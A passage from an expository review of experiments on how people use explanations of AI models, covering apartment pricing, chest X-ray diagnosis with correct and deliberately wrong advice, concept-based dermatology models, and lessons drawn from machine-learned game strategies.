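The ratings in the credit experiment barely reflected the improvement. Participants who had used the full chatbot read the SHAP chart much better than those who had seen only the chart and a note, but they did not find it significantly easier to understand. Those whose chatbot explained the limits without offering another chart also understood the SHAP chart better than the group without a chatbot, but rated it as less detailed. A developer who chose between those two versions by that rating would have picked the one without a chatbot.

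## Lay people using a simple model of apartment prices

People mostly use SHAP charts for models that are too large to read. A model that prices apartments from two features is transparent, since anyone can read it in full. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues tested what lay people gain from seeing such a model's weights. They ran four experiments with a total of 3,800 participants and registered their hypotheses before each one.

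### A price that anyone can work out

The researchers collected apartment sales from the Upper West Side of New York between 2013 and 2015 and fitted a linear model to them. As Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues explained to participants, the version with two features computes

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

For an apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet, the model predicts a price of 350,000 + 925,000 − 260,000 = $1,015,000. Participants saw this rounded to the nearest $100,000, as $1.0 million. The apartment had sold for $925,000.

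A second version kept these three numbers and added weights for six more features, such as the number of bedrooms and the distance from the subway. With one exception, the researchers chose apartments for which both versions gave the same rounded price, so participants saw the same prices and differed only in what they saw of the model.

For the first experiment, the researchers recruited 1,250 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and paid each of them $2.50. They randomly assigned participants a model with two or eight features and either showed or hid its weights, which made four groups. A fifth group had no model. Every participant could see all eight features of each apartment.

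Participants practised on ten apartments, for which they learned the true sale price after giving their own estimate. They then worked through twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would output, which is a simulation test, then saw its output and estimated what the apartment had really sold for. The table shows average distances in thousands of dollars for the first ten of these apartments, which were all ordinary:

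| Display | People | From guess to model's price | From final estimate to model's price | From final estimate to sale price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, weights visible | 248 | 132 | 155 | 233 |
| Eight features, weights visible | 247 | 261 | 164 | 248 |
| Two features, weights hidden | 247 | 206 | 144 | 232 |
| Eight features, weights hidden | 256 | 239 | 151 | 234 |
| No model | 252 | – | – | 331 |

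### Predicting the model and following it

People who saw two weights were the best at predicting the model's output, but they were still off by $132,000 on average. Anyone who calculated the output from the weights would have been off by at most $50,000 because of rounding, so many of these people probably judged by eye. People who saw eight weights did worse at this task than people who saw none, so showing the weights helped only when there were few of them.

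On the ten ordinary apartments, participants would have been more accurate on average if they had copied the model. Its average error was about $178,000, compared with at least $232,000 for participants. The researchers had expected people to follow a short, visible formula more closely than a long, hidden one, but found no significant difference. People who saw the short formula rated their confidence in the model's prices a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale, but this difference was not significant when the researchers repeated the experiment.

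### Three bathrooms in 726 square feet

The last two apartments were traps. The model adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however small the apartment, and the researchers looked for cases where this would go badly wrong. One trap was an invented apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet (67 square metres):

3 × $350,000 + 726 × $1,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000.

With one bathroom, the same apartment would come to $816,000. The model thus values two spare bathrooms in a one-bedroom apartment at $700,000.

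People who saw the two weights estimated $1.48 million on average, almost exactly the model's rounded price of $1.5 million. The other three groups with a model averaged between $1.25 million and $1.38 million, and people without a model guessed lower than those with one. Overall, people who could see weights stayed closer to the inflated price than people who could not.

The other trap was a real one-bedroom, two-bathroom apartment that had sold for $649,000 but that the two-feature model priced at $1.19 million. People who saw the model's weights again gave less accurate estimates, and people without any model gave the most accurate ones. The model's mistake was less obvious this time, and the groups did not differ significantly in how far their estimates were from the model's price. That measure treats estimates above and below the model's price alike, so it can miss a difference in accuracy.

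The group that did best on the simulation test was therefore the most misled by the three-bathroom apartment. Its members had understood the formula correctly, but a formula does not show where it stops working. The weights did contain a clue, and the researchers had used them to design the traps. But the researchers were looking for a weakness, like the doctors who caught the asthma error in the pneumonia model, while the participants were trying to estimate a price.

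### Did the weights distract people?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had expected visible weights to make mistakes easier to catch. They suggested two reasons for the opposite result. People may have seen so many numbers that they overlooked the odd combination of rooms. They may also have anchored on their own guess of the model's price, which was still on the screen when they made their final estimate. Those who understood the model best had correctly guessed that its price would be high. People who could not see the weights often assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they guessed lower.

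A third experiment, with 1,000 new participants, gave the researchers a hint. It measured how far people moved towards the model's advice. If u₁ is a person's first estimate, m the model's price and u₂ the final estimate, the weight of advice is

|u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|.

Someone who first estimates $900,000, sees a model price of $1.2 million and settles on $1.0 million has moved one third of the way to the model's price, so their weight of advice is one third. Weight of advice did not differ significantly between the short visible formula and the long hidden one either. It also did not matter whether the advice came from a "model" or a "human expert".

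In the third experiment, the researchers had everyone price all twelve apartments before seeing the model, to measure their first estimates. People who saw weights were no worse at correcting the two mistakes this time, perhaps because they had already noticed the odd layouts. But this experiment also had a shorter practice phase and no simulation test, so the different result can't be attributed to estimating first alone.

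The fourth experiment tested the explanation more directly. It used only the two-feature model, and its 800 new participants did not guess the model's output, which removed that anchor. Half of them saw a red warning above the trap apartments that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual, with a request to take this into account. The researchers also added a more extreme trap, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet. The average estimates, in millions of dollars, were:

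| Display | 726 square feet | 350 square feet |
|---|---|---|
| Weights visible, no warning | 1.43 | 1.03 |
| Weights hidden, no warning | 1.32 | 0.92 |
| Weights visible, warning | 1.27 | 0.89 |
| Weights hidden, warning | 1.27 | 0.84 |
| Model's price | 1.5 | 1.1 |

Without the warning, showing people the weights again kept them closer to the inflated price. Nobody had made a guess, so anchoring on one can't be the whole reason. With the warning, the difference between visible and hidden weights was no longer significant.

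This fits the idea that the weights drew attention away from the apartment, but it doesn't prove it. The warning told people both what was wrong and what to do about it, which might have helped whatever the cause. Another possible cause is that a visible sum looks like a good reason for a price. Overload also fits the first experiment poorly, because people with eight weights had the most to read but were less misled by the three-bathroom apartment than people with two. The fourth experiment left out the eight-feature model, so it could not settle this. The researchers did not record what people looked at or thought, and they recommend interviews and similar methods to find out.

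They also suggest that software should flag unusual cases, ask users for their own estimate first, and hide a model's workings until someone asks for them. The warning in the fourth experiment supports flagging. Hiding the workings is less well tested, but it fits Kaur and colleagues' finding that practitioners who had to look for information answered more accurately than those who received charts at once.

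### Would it happen with real buyers?

Most participants had probably never shopped for an apartment in Manhattan, where prices are far higher than in the rest of the country, so the second experiment divided the prices by ten to roughly match typical American ones. The results were nearly the same with 750 new participants. People who saw two weights priced the three-bathroom apartment at $146,000 on average, while the model's price was $150,000.

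Paid online workers may also be careless, especially when they earn the same for a bad estimate as for a good one. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues reply that earlier studies found reputable Mechanical Turk workers about as attentive as people from commercial panels and universities, and they admitted only workers with approval ratings above 97%. They add that random assignment spreads workers who misstate their personal details evenly across the groups. The same should hold for careless workers, so the comparison between displays is probably fair. It is weaker evidence about people with money at stake, who might examine the apartment before they look at any formula, or calculate the formula's result and then ask why it is so high.

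The harm from visible weights appeared in three of the four experiments. Each experiment used new people, but the same team ran them all on the same website with a single kind of model, and every apartment chosen because the model would misprice it had too many bathrooms. The researchers think other models, tasks or users might give different results. Expertise in machine learning is probably not enough protection, however, since the data scientists Kaur and colleagues studied also missed faults visible in their charts.

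People who used the two-feature model also had information about each apartment that the model didn't use. Psychologists call this the broken leg problem. A formula may predict very well who will go to the cinema this week, but anyone who knows that a person has just broken a leg should ignore its prediction for that person. Here the extra information was the number of bedrooms, which participants could see on the screen. The eight-feature model included bedrooms but still made the mistake, because it only adds up its features and cannot compare bathrooms with bedrooms.

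### Carrying an explanation to the wrong task

In a small pilot study for the third experiment, people estimated each apartment's price before seeing the model and its predicted price. Those who saw the two-feature formula soon made initial estimates closer to the model's prices, apparently because they had learned the weights and applied them to later apartments. This is useful for ordinary apartments and comes close to knowledge extraction, though the researchers compared these estimates with the model's prices, not the true ones.

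The same habit causes errors when the next case follows a different rule. *Transferable XAI* (Wang, Zhang and Lim, 2026) describes an earlier model by Bo and colleagues that priced small houses at $63 per square foot of living area and houses above 2,500 square feet at $240. A person who had learned only the first rate would value 500 extra square feet in a large house at $31,500, but the model would add $120,000.

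Wang and colleagues studied what happens when the prediction itself changes. Their participants learned how one model estimated, for example, the risk of diabetes, and then had to predict the outputs for heart disease. In another version, they moved between fine and coarse particles in the air of Beijing. Neural networks made the predictions, and the display approximated each one by a weighted sum. In the health example, body mass index had about the same weight for both diseases, and age counted 1.6 times as much for heart disease. The weight for average blood sugar became 5.1 times smaller and changed sign. If an extra percentage point of blood sugar added 10 points to the diabetes score, it would therefore subtract about 2 from the heart disease score. (This describes the model and is no reason to think that high blood sugar protects the heart.)

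Sixteen students first thought aloud while they worked. Those who had seen no explanation for the second disease tended to apply the weights from the first, and one described multiplying the new patient's values by the old weights. In a related study with 14 students, the prediction stayed the same but some of the features changed. One student copied the old weights into the same positions in the new table, even where the features had changed. In the air pollution version, this would have given temperature the weight of air pressure, although the two act in opposite directions.

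These students had little other information, so reusing the weights was a reasonable guess. They made a similar mistake to the people who accepted $1.5 million for the three-bathroom apartment. Both groups correctly understood a set of weights but had no indication of where those weights stopped applying.

Wang and colleagues recruited 400 people online for their main experiment on changing tasks. Everyone saw weights for the first task. For the second, they saw either no weights, the old weights, the new weights, or the old weights with a note on how each one had changed. These notes, such as "5.1× smaller" with a red label for a change of direction, showed most clearly what people could carry over from the first task. People who saw them were generally the best at predicting the second model's output and recalling how its weights differed from the first model's. However, they did not rate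 their display as significantly easier to use than the others.

When the features changed instead of the task, these notes needed a grid of numbers, which two students, from public administration and nursing, could not follow. The online participants also earned a bonus for accurate answers, and Wang and colleagues expect the notes to help less where people have no reward for reading carefully.

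## Chest X-ray advice given to radiologists and to other doctors

The people who priced apartments had little knowledge of their own with which to judge the model's output, but doctors who read chest X-rays have years of training. Radiologists specialise in medical images, while doctors in internal and emergency medicine often look at chest X-rays but have had less practice interpreting them. Several experiments gave both groups the same diagnostic advice, some of it wrong. These experiments can test whether readers who know more about a subject also learn more from a message about it.

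### Highlighted regions and typical examples

A local explanation gives the reason for one output. For an X-ray, it is usually an arrow, a box or a heat map that marks the region said to support the diagnosis. A global explanation describes how the model works in general. If a model compares each new image with typical images of each disease, its developers can convey this by showing the patient's X-ray beside a typical image of the disease.

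The simplest way to compute a heat map is to cover one patch of the image at a time and run the model again. Suppose a model gives an X-ray a pneumonia score of 0.80, and the score drops to 0.35 when a grey square covers the lower left lung. That patch gets a value of 0.45. If covering a collarbone lowers the score only to 0.79, the collarbone gets a value of 0.01. The software then colours each patch by its value.

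Grad-CAM, a common method for neural networks, gets a similar picture without covering anything. Deep inside such a network are many coarse grids of numbers, each of which responds to some visual pattern. Let Aᵏᵢⱼ be the value of grid k at position (i, j), and let αₖ be the average amount by which the disease score would rise per unit of increase in that grid's values. The heat at each position is

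max(0, Σₖ αₖ · Aᵏᵢⱼ),

and the software stretches the result over the X-ray.

A heat map shows where the network responded but not why. The closest thing to a reason is which patterns it responded to, and the sum over k merges those into one colour. A bright patch on the lower left lung therefore looks the same whether the network responded to infected tissue, fluid or a tube that happened to lie there.

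Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* describes a test of seven widely used heat map methods on ten conditions. The heat maps located disease less well than clinicians did. This doesn't prove that the heat maps were unfaithful to the model, since a model may really have relied on the wrong part of the image.

### Wrong advice from a machine or a colleague

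Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, recruited 138 radiologists and 127 doctors from internal and emergency medicine in the United States and Canada. Each participant received eight chest X-rays, each with a short patient history and advice consisting of a list of findings and a proposed diagnosis. The advice was wrong in two cases, chosen at random, and correct in the other six. Half of the participants were told that it came from an AI system called CHEST-AI, and the others that it came from an experienced radiologist, Dr. S. Johnson. Human experts had written all of the advice and no model was involved, so the experiment tested only how doctors respond to advice labelled in this way.

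Radiologists did about 40% better with correct advice than with wrong advice, and the other doctors about 38% better. They responded to the two wrong diagnoses as follows:

| Response | Radiologists | Internal and emergency medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected both | 28% | 17% |
| Rejected one | 44% | 41% |
| Accepted both | 28% | 42% |

Radiologists thus accepted about half of the wrong diagnoses, and the other doctors about 62%. The true error rates were probably higher, because Gaube and colleagues counted any rejection of a wrong diagnosis as a correct answer, even if the doctor replaced it with another wrong one.

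The doctors had some sense of when the advice was wrong. On a scale from 1 to 7, radiologists rated the quality of wrong advice about one point lower than that of correct advice, and the other doctors rated it about half a point lower. Both groups were also less confident in their wrong diagnoses than in their correct ones. But many still accepted the wrong diagnosis they were given. Radiologists also rated advice about half a point lower when it was labelled as coming from an AI rather than a radiologist, but this scepticism did not show in their diagnoses, since the label made no significant difference to their accuracy.

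Gaube and colleagues suspect that the timing of the advice mattered. Doctors normally look at a case themselves before asking a colleague for advice. In the experiment they had the advice from the start, so they may have searched the X-ray for signs that confirmed it. In one case the patient had a broken rib, but the wrong advice was a diagnosis of a lung nodule. Overlapping ribs can look like a nodule, but doctors could have found the fracture by adjusting the contrast and magnifying the image.

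Experience protects readers more in other studies, though never completely. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers rated 20% of mammograms correctly, down from 80%, and very experienced readers rated 46% correctly, down from 82%.

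### What arrows and boxes added

*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) is a follow-up that tested 106 radiologists and 117 other doctors on the same cases. This time all the advice was correct. Each doctor saw half of the X-rays with arrows pointing to the area the diagnosis was based on. The arrows raised the accuracy of the non-radiologists by 5.7 percentage points, which was statistically significant, and that of the radiologists by 3.4 points, which was not. Non-radiologists with arrows and the AI label diagnosed 87% of cases correctly, compared with 88% for radiologists with neither.

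The results don't establish that arrows help less expert doctors more, although the paper's title suggests they do. The gain was significant in only one group, but that doesn't show that the groups differ, and the two gains are only 2.3 points apart. Radiologists also had little room to improve, and on the hardest case the arrows seemed to help them too. A more basic problem is that the advice was always correct, so a doctor who agreed with all of it without looking at an X-ray would have scored 100%. It is therefore unclear whether the arrows helped doctors see the disease or just made them agree more often.

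Another team reused the eight cases in 2022 with 132 radiologists and 88 other doctors in the United States, and brought back the wrong advice. The doctors first opened each X-ray without advice, then saw a diagnosis, a stated confidence between 65% and 94%, and one of two explanations: a box around the relevant region, or a typical X-ray of the proposed disease next to the patient's. Radiologists had again made both the advice and the explanations.

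| Advice | Explanation | Correct diagnoses | Seconds spent on the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Box | 541 of 583 (93%) | 19.0 |
| Correct | Typical example | 617 of 723 (85%) | 22.7 |
| Wrong | Box | 45 of 191 (24%) | 19.6 |
| Wrong | Typical example | 62 of 238 (26%) | 23.5 |

Boxes led to more accurate diagnoses than typical examples did when the advice was correct. The difference was not significant when the advice was wrong, though there were also fewer such cases. Boxes also saved time. But the type of explanation did not significantly affect the doctors' confidence in their diagnoses or how useful they rated the tool, so they seem not to have noticed its effect on their accuracy and speed.

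The researchers measured trust by how quickly a doctor's diagnosis came to match the advice. Boxes increased this kind of trust whether the advice was right or wrong. This suggests that boxes improved results with correct advice by making doctors readier to accept the diagnosis.

The totals support the same conclusion. Anyone who copied the advice every time would have been right in 75% of cases. Doctors who saw boxes were right in 76%, and doctors who saw typical examples in 71%. So on average the doctors' own reading of the X-ray added almost nothing to the accuracy of the boxed advice. The advice was wrong in a quarter of cases, which is a lot, and the researchers had chosen errors that looked plausible, so these results don't apply directly to a good tool in a hospital. They do show that looking at the image first is a weak safeguard, at least when doctors don't have to commit to a diagnosis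 before they see the advice.

### A model that looked at bones

In the 2022 experiment, the boxes and typical examples that accompanied wrong advice gave doctors no special reason to distrust it. Heat maps from a real model might give them one, if they showed that the model relied on the wrong part of the image. The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical software, has called on developers to make the logic of AI models as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* (2023) reports that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether clinicians would catch errors in that logic.

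They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants and gave them real cases of acute respiratory failure. The task was to judge whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Without AI, participants were right 73% of the time. They then saw three cases with a reasonably accurate model and three with a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model, for example, gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. Half of the participants also saw heat maps. Their accuracy changed from the baseline by the following number of percentage points:

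| Model | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The harm from the biased model was far larger than the benefit from the good model, and the heat maps made no significant difference to that harm. Their estimated benefit was 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they may have recovered more than half of the loss or made it slightly worse, but they almost certainly did not eliminate it.

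This result counts against the hope that faithful explanations will expose a bad model. The heat maps were supposed to explain a diagnosis of lung disease, but they correctly highlighted the bones, whose density reveals a patient's age. Clinicians don't need special knowledge of machine learning to find that odd. Jabbour attributed the difficulty to clinicians having to understand both the explanation itself and what it is communicating. Some may not have known what the colours meant, while others may have understood them and followed the model's score anyway. Diagnostic accuracy alone isn't enough to tell these cases apart.

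The clinicians were trying to diagnose patients and, like the people who priced apartments, were not inspecting a model. They had only three cases in which to notice that the model was biased.

### Do experts take more from the advice?

Experts resist wrong advice better, but the evidence that they gain more from correct advice is weak, and some of it suggests they gain less. The experiments with radiologists and other doctors included no cases without advice, so they cannot show how much the advice helped. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a 2026 study of collapsed lungs on X-rays, cites a Taiwanese experiment in which the most junior readers improved most with AI. Wrong suggestions also mislead these readers the most. But experienced doctors can also gain a lot. Emergency specialists in the 2026 study improved by 42.6 points on subtle cases.

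A similar pattern appears within a single specialty. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) tested doctors training in radiology, who assessed breast images with cancer risk estimates written by a language model. They chose the right next step for the patient in 84% of cases when the estimate was correct and in 67% when it was deliberately wrong. Wrong estimates clearly reduced the accuracy of trainees in their early years, while advanced trainees stayed about as accurate as before.

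HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports an experiment by Xu and colleagues in which people with no medical training judged whether moles were cancerous and clinicians listed possible diagnoses for skin conditions. Every form of explanation made the lay people more accurate, largely because they deferred to the AI. Explanations from a language model were especially persuasive. The original paper's title refers to "divergent impacts" on the two groups, but the groups did different tasks, so expertise may not explain all of the divergence.

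Deferring to the model like this is sensible for someone who can't tell a harmless mole from a melanoma, if the model is usually right. But it isn't knowledge extraction, because a person who became more accurate by agreeing more often would be no better at judging moles without the model.

### Explanations in medical terms

A concept bottleneck model first estimates whether certain concepts, such as "plaque" or "scale" on the skin, are present in an image, and then computes its diagnosis from those estimates alone. The doctor can read in words what the model detected, whereas with a heat map the doctor has to guess. A user who disagrees about a concept can correct it and see whether the diagnosis changes.

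In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) gave such a model to 12 doctors with expertise in dermatology. It used 22 concepts, which the doctors could adjust with sliders. Each doctor judged ten images, on which the model was 70% accurate. The doctors were right 78% of the time, and those who used the sliders did no better than those who didn't. Half of the doctors could view heat maps. They scored 82%, compared with 75% for the rest, but with six people in each group that difference could easily be chance.

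The sliders showed that the model and the doctors gave different weight to the same terms, which a heat map would not have done. Only 14 of the doctors' 93 corrections changed the model's diagnosis, and the corrections generally made the list of concepts more accurate without improving the diagnosis. A doctor who read "plaque" on the screen could therefore easily have overestimated how much it affected the output.

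Doctors agreed with the model's original diagnosis on 66% of the images where they moved a slider and on 82% of the others. Furby and colleagues think this suggests that using the sliders brought doctors' trust closer to the model's real accuracy. Another explanation may be that doctors moved the sliders when they already disagreed with the model.

In an experiment from the same paper, 104 lay people, mostly students and university staff, played blackjack with a model's advice. The concepts were facts such as the total value of the player's cards. With an accurate model, players who saw the concepts made the right move 91% of the time, compared with 85% for those who saw only the advice. With a less accurate model, the figures were 81% and 78%. Players could easily check these concepts against the cards on the table, whereas even dermatologists may disagree about a plaque. All the doctors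 saw concepts, so it is unknown whether the concepts helped them.

### False reassurance

Critics think explanations of single predictions offer less insight than they appear to. Babic and colleagues, as summarised in HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, argue that an opaque model still makes the decision and a separate procedure produces a rationale afterwards. The rationale sheds little light on how the model works but makes readers feel they understand it better, which they call "ersatz understanding". *To explain or not to explain?* (2022) adds that clinicians may mistake a correlation in an explanation for a cause. It also reports the view that doctors care less about how a system reached its output than about whether the output has been shown to be accurate.

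*A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 physicians, 88% of whom agreed that it was important for an AI to explain its diagnosis. They preferred a box combined with a written report. Yet half of them trusted false diagnoses, across all the kinds of explanation in the survey. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026), ten specialists assessed the spread of lung cancer with a simulated AI. Every type of explanation made them more willing to adopt it, and they found the explanations useful for confirming or challenging its advice. Like users' sense that they understand SHAP charts, such ratings are poor evidence that explanations help, because false reassurance would raise them too.

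The content of an explanation may be only weakly related to the trust it creates. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024) compared clinicians' reasons with an AI's on images where both had reached the same diagnosis. Clinicians trusted the AI slightly more when its reasons overlapped with their own (correlation 0.09).

The critics are right that the explanations tested so far don't reliably help doctors catch errors, but there is much less evidence that they make the errors worse. Boxes led doctors to accept wrong advice faster, but not measurably more often. Clinicians who saw heat maps from the biased model did no worse than those who saw none.

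Explanations might work better in a different form, and language models have made new forms possible. An early version of *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways for a language model to present a diagnosis to physicians. With step-by-step reasoning, physicians were 12.2% more accurate than without any AI, and 7.2% more accurate than with the model's bare answer. They were less accurate with a list of alternative diagnoses than with the bare answer. Spitzer and colleagues think that visible reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's mistakes. But text can also persuade people of a mistake. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports both effects.

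The other response is to train doctors first, as Gaube and colleagues suggested in 2021, using selected cases that show a tool's strengths and weaknesses. Clinicians who had seen a heat map highlight the bones, and learned what was wrong with it, might recognise a similar error later. None of the experiments with wrong advice tried such training. The closest evidence comes from lay people reading SHAP charts, who drew fewer unsupported conclusions after practising with a chatbot that explained the charts' limits.

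Staff who use such tools with real patients give a more favourable account. *Implementing computer-aided detection for TB active case finding* (2026) is based on interviews about software that screens chest X-rays for tuberculosis in Manila. Medical staff said that when the software's score and heat map differed from their own judgement, they examined the image more thoroughly. Most doctors in the experiments did the opposite, although people may be more likely to remember the times they checked than the times they did not. Staff with only basic skill in reading X-rays found the heat maps helpful for spotting abnormalities, and one called the software "very didactic, very easy to follow". Testing whether it had taught them anything would require having them read new X-rays with the software switched off.

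## Teaching people what game-playing programs have learned

Games are convenient for transfer tests, which need a task that people can do without the machine and that somebody can score. Chess programs have long been stronger than any human player, so people may have something to learn from them. Researchers can compare a player's moves before and after a lesson.

### Weak, strong and ultra-strong learning

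In 1988 Donald Michie, a pioneer of machine learning, ranked learning systems by what people can learn from them. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) describes his three levels. A weak system improves at its task with more data but explains nothing. A strong system also expresses what it has learned in symbols that people can interpret, such as rules. An ultra-strong system also teaches its users, so that after studying its explanations they do measurably better on new cases than people who have studied examples on their own.

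On this scale, the neural networks of the pneumonia project were weak, and the three-frequency rule for brain tumours was strong. The highest level is demanding because it requires a comparison with self-study. People usually improve with practice, so a better score after a lesson doesn't show that the explanation helped.

Muggleton and colleagues (2018) were the first to demonstrate such an effect, thirty years after Michie described it. They used inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning in which both the examples and the result are statements in logic. Given a family tree and some pairs of grandparents and grandchildren, for instance, such a program could learn that X is a grandparent of Y if X is a parent of one of Y's parents. In their experiment, people who saw the rules the program had learned became more accurate at classifying new examples.

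### Noughts and crosses in disguise

Some of the same researchers then moved from classification to a game, where a player also has to think about the opponent's replies. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) turned Michie's requirement into a subtraction:

explanatory effect = C_ex − C.

Here C is the average accuracy on new cases of people who briefly studied examples on their own, and C_ex is the accuracy of people who studied an explanation based on the learned rules. If the first group gets 60% right and the second 70%, the effect is +10 points. The effect can also be negative, meaning the explanation is harmful.

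The researchers' program learned to win at noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). They first tried to teach its strategy using the ordinary game, to undergraduates in London, pupils at a German middle school and online workers, but found no consistent effect in any group. The adults already played well, so they had little room to improve, and the researchers thought the amount of information had overwhelmed the pupils.

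So the researchers disguised noughts and crosses as the Island Game. Two players take turns to occupy nine territories on three islands, and each territory has one or more resources. A player wins by holding all three territories of an island or three territories with the same resource. The islands can stand for the three rows of the noughts and crosses grid, and the resources for its three columns and two diagonals. A player who doesn't recognise the game has to work out its strategy again.

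The program's strategy uses pairs. A pair is two marks by one player in a line whose third square is empty. The program's rule for winning in two moves is to make a move that leaves the player with exactly two pairs and the opponent with none. Suppose, on the ordinary board, that X holds the top-left and bottom-left corners, and O holds the top-middle and middle-left squares. If X takes the bottom-right corner, X has one pair in the bottom row and another on the diagonal. O cannot win immediately and can block only one pair, so X wins by completing the other.

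Under the rule for winning in three moves, X must create exactly one pair, which O has to block, and must then be able to win in two moves from the resulting position. In the example, X held only the top-left corner and O held the top-middle square. X then took the bottom-left corner, which forced O to block at middle-left. The player has to remember the two-move rule while applying the three-move rule.

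### Help with two moves, harm with three

Participants first chose moves in 15 positions, five for each length of win. They then studied nine more, choosing between two moves each time and learning which was right. Half the participants also received an explanation in words and pictures for each position. The researchers had translated these explanations from the program's rules, with some adjustments by hand. Each explanation described why the right move worked and compared it with what could follow from the wrong one. Everyone then took the first test again with the positions rotated and flipped.

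The researchers analysed 58 of the 90 online workers, 29 in each group, whose scores on the first test were within one standard deviation of the average. The two groups had started out about equal on both two-move and three-move wins. Afterwards, the group with explanations did better than the self-study group on two-move wins (p = 0.028), but explanations made people worse on three-move wins (p = 0.005). There was no significant difference on one-move wins.

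The harm is better supported than the benefit. The researchers tested three kinds of position, which gave them three chances to find an effect. A simple correction for this would require a p-value below 0.017, and only the result for three-move wins meets that threshold. Including only middling scorers doesn't bias the comparison, because the researchers assigned them to the two groups at random, but the result may not hold for people who grasp the game quickly or struggle with it. A group of students was too small to provide useful evidence, with seven middling scorers who saw explanations and two who did not.

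Other participants had to describe in writing why they had made certain moves. Online workers who had seen the explanations described the strategy well in only 2 of 37 answers about two-move wins, compared with 1 of 33 for those who hadn't seen them. Nobody described the strategy for a three-move win well. Most of the questions were about moves that people had got wrong or hesitated over, so these figures probably understate what they knew. Still, the lesson on two-move wins may have improved people's play more than their ability to state the rule.

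### The cognitive window

Ai and colleagues explain their results by a "cognitive window", a range within which a rule is simple enough to learn and saves enough effort to be worth learning. One limit concerns the number of possible strategies among which a learner has to find the right one:

B = mⁿ · p^((1 + j)n).

The program builds each rule from one of m templates, fills the template's slots with p basic notions, and allows at most j conditions per rule. The number of rules that everyone in a group can take in is n. This game has four templates, two notions (making a move and counting pairs) and at most two conditions per rule, which allows 4 · 2³ = 32 possible rules and 32ⁿ possible strategies. The limit is 1,024 strategies for a group that can handle two rules and about a million for a group that can handle four. The three-move strategy has seven rules when written out in full, which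 puts it in a space of about 34 billion strategies. The researchers expect an explanation to do harm when it exceeds a group's limit.

The other limit is the effort of applying a rule, estimated by counting the symbols a person would have to process at each step. An explanation should help only if its rule takes less effort than solving the problem from the basic rules of the game. For a one-move win, the program's rule is to make a move that wins, so it saves no effort. For a two-move win, counting pairs spares the player from checking every possible reply (four in the example above).

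The theory fits the results, but the experiment was a weak test of it. The researchers used what participants wrote in the same experiment to estimate that online workers could handle two rules and students four. Any limit from two to six would have led to the same conclusions. The formula also doesn't explain why an overly complex strategy should make people play worse instead of merely failing to help. The researchers think people learned only part of the strategy. For example, someone who remembered "make exactly one pair" but forgot the rest might force a block and gain nothing from it.

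If the problem is taking in too much at once, teaching a strategy in parts should help. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* with people who had no background in programming. Participants sorted fruit by weight with a balance scale, and the strategy they were taught was merge sort, which repeatedly combines short sorted rows into longer ones. People who learned to merge two rows before they learned to sort did better than those who learned in the opposite order. Some rediscovered how to divide the problem into smaller ones, and explanations from the machine-learned rules helped people adapt their strategies to perform better.

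### Explanations written by language models

In these experiments, the researchers wrote templates by hand to turn a program's rules into English, which takes an expert's time for every new subject. In 2025, Ai and colleagues tried to automate this work with language models. Their task was to find the one faulty gate in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible, which is not a game but has an equally clear strategy.

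The best first test divides the possible faults as evenly as it can. If p is the share of possible faults in the smaller of the two groups, the expected information from the test, in bits, is

−p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p).

With eight possible faults, a test that separates four from four gives 1 bit of information, and one that separates one from seven gives only 0.54. An inductive logic program learned from circuits to choose the most informative test. Language models specialised in code then described the learned program in plain English, another model combined their descriptions into one explanation, and other models graded the results.

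The graders found these explanations more accessible and more educational than the handwritten templates from the earlier studies. The researchers then read the top-graded quarter of the explanations and chose those that were technically correct. For one of the three lessons, other explanations with high grades had ignored the structure of the circuit and would have taught people a wrong method.

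The human trial included 144 people: 40 studied on their own, 62 received explanations from the language models and 42 received short explanations written by experts. All of them then chose first tests for circuits, blocked water pipes and a search through an ordered list, where the same strategy applies. The groups did not differ significantly on any of the three tasks (p = 0.32, 0.85 and 0.41).

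Among the 56 people who had done best on the first question, the experts' explanations, which kept to the central rule, improved performance on circuits, while the language models' longer explanations made no difference. This fits the idea of a cognitive window, but the researchers chose the comparison after the experiment, had about 19 people per group, and measured ability with a single question.

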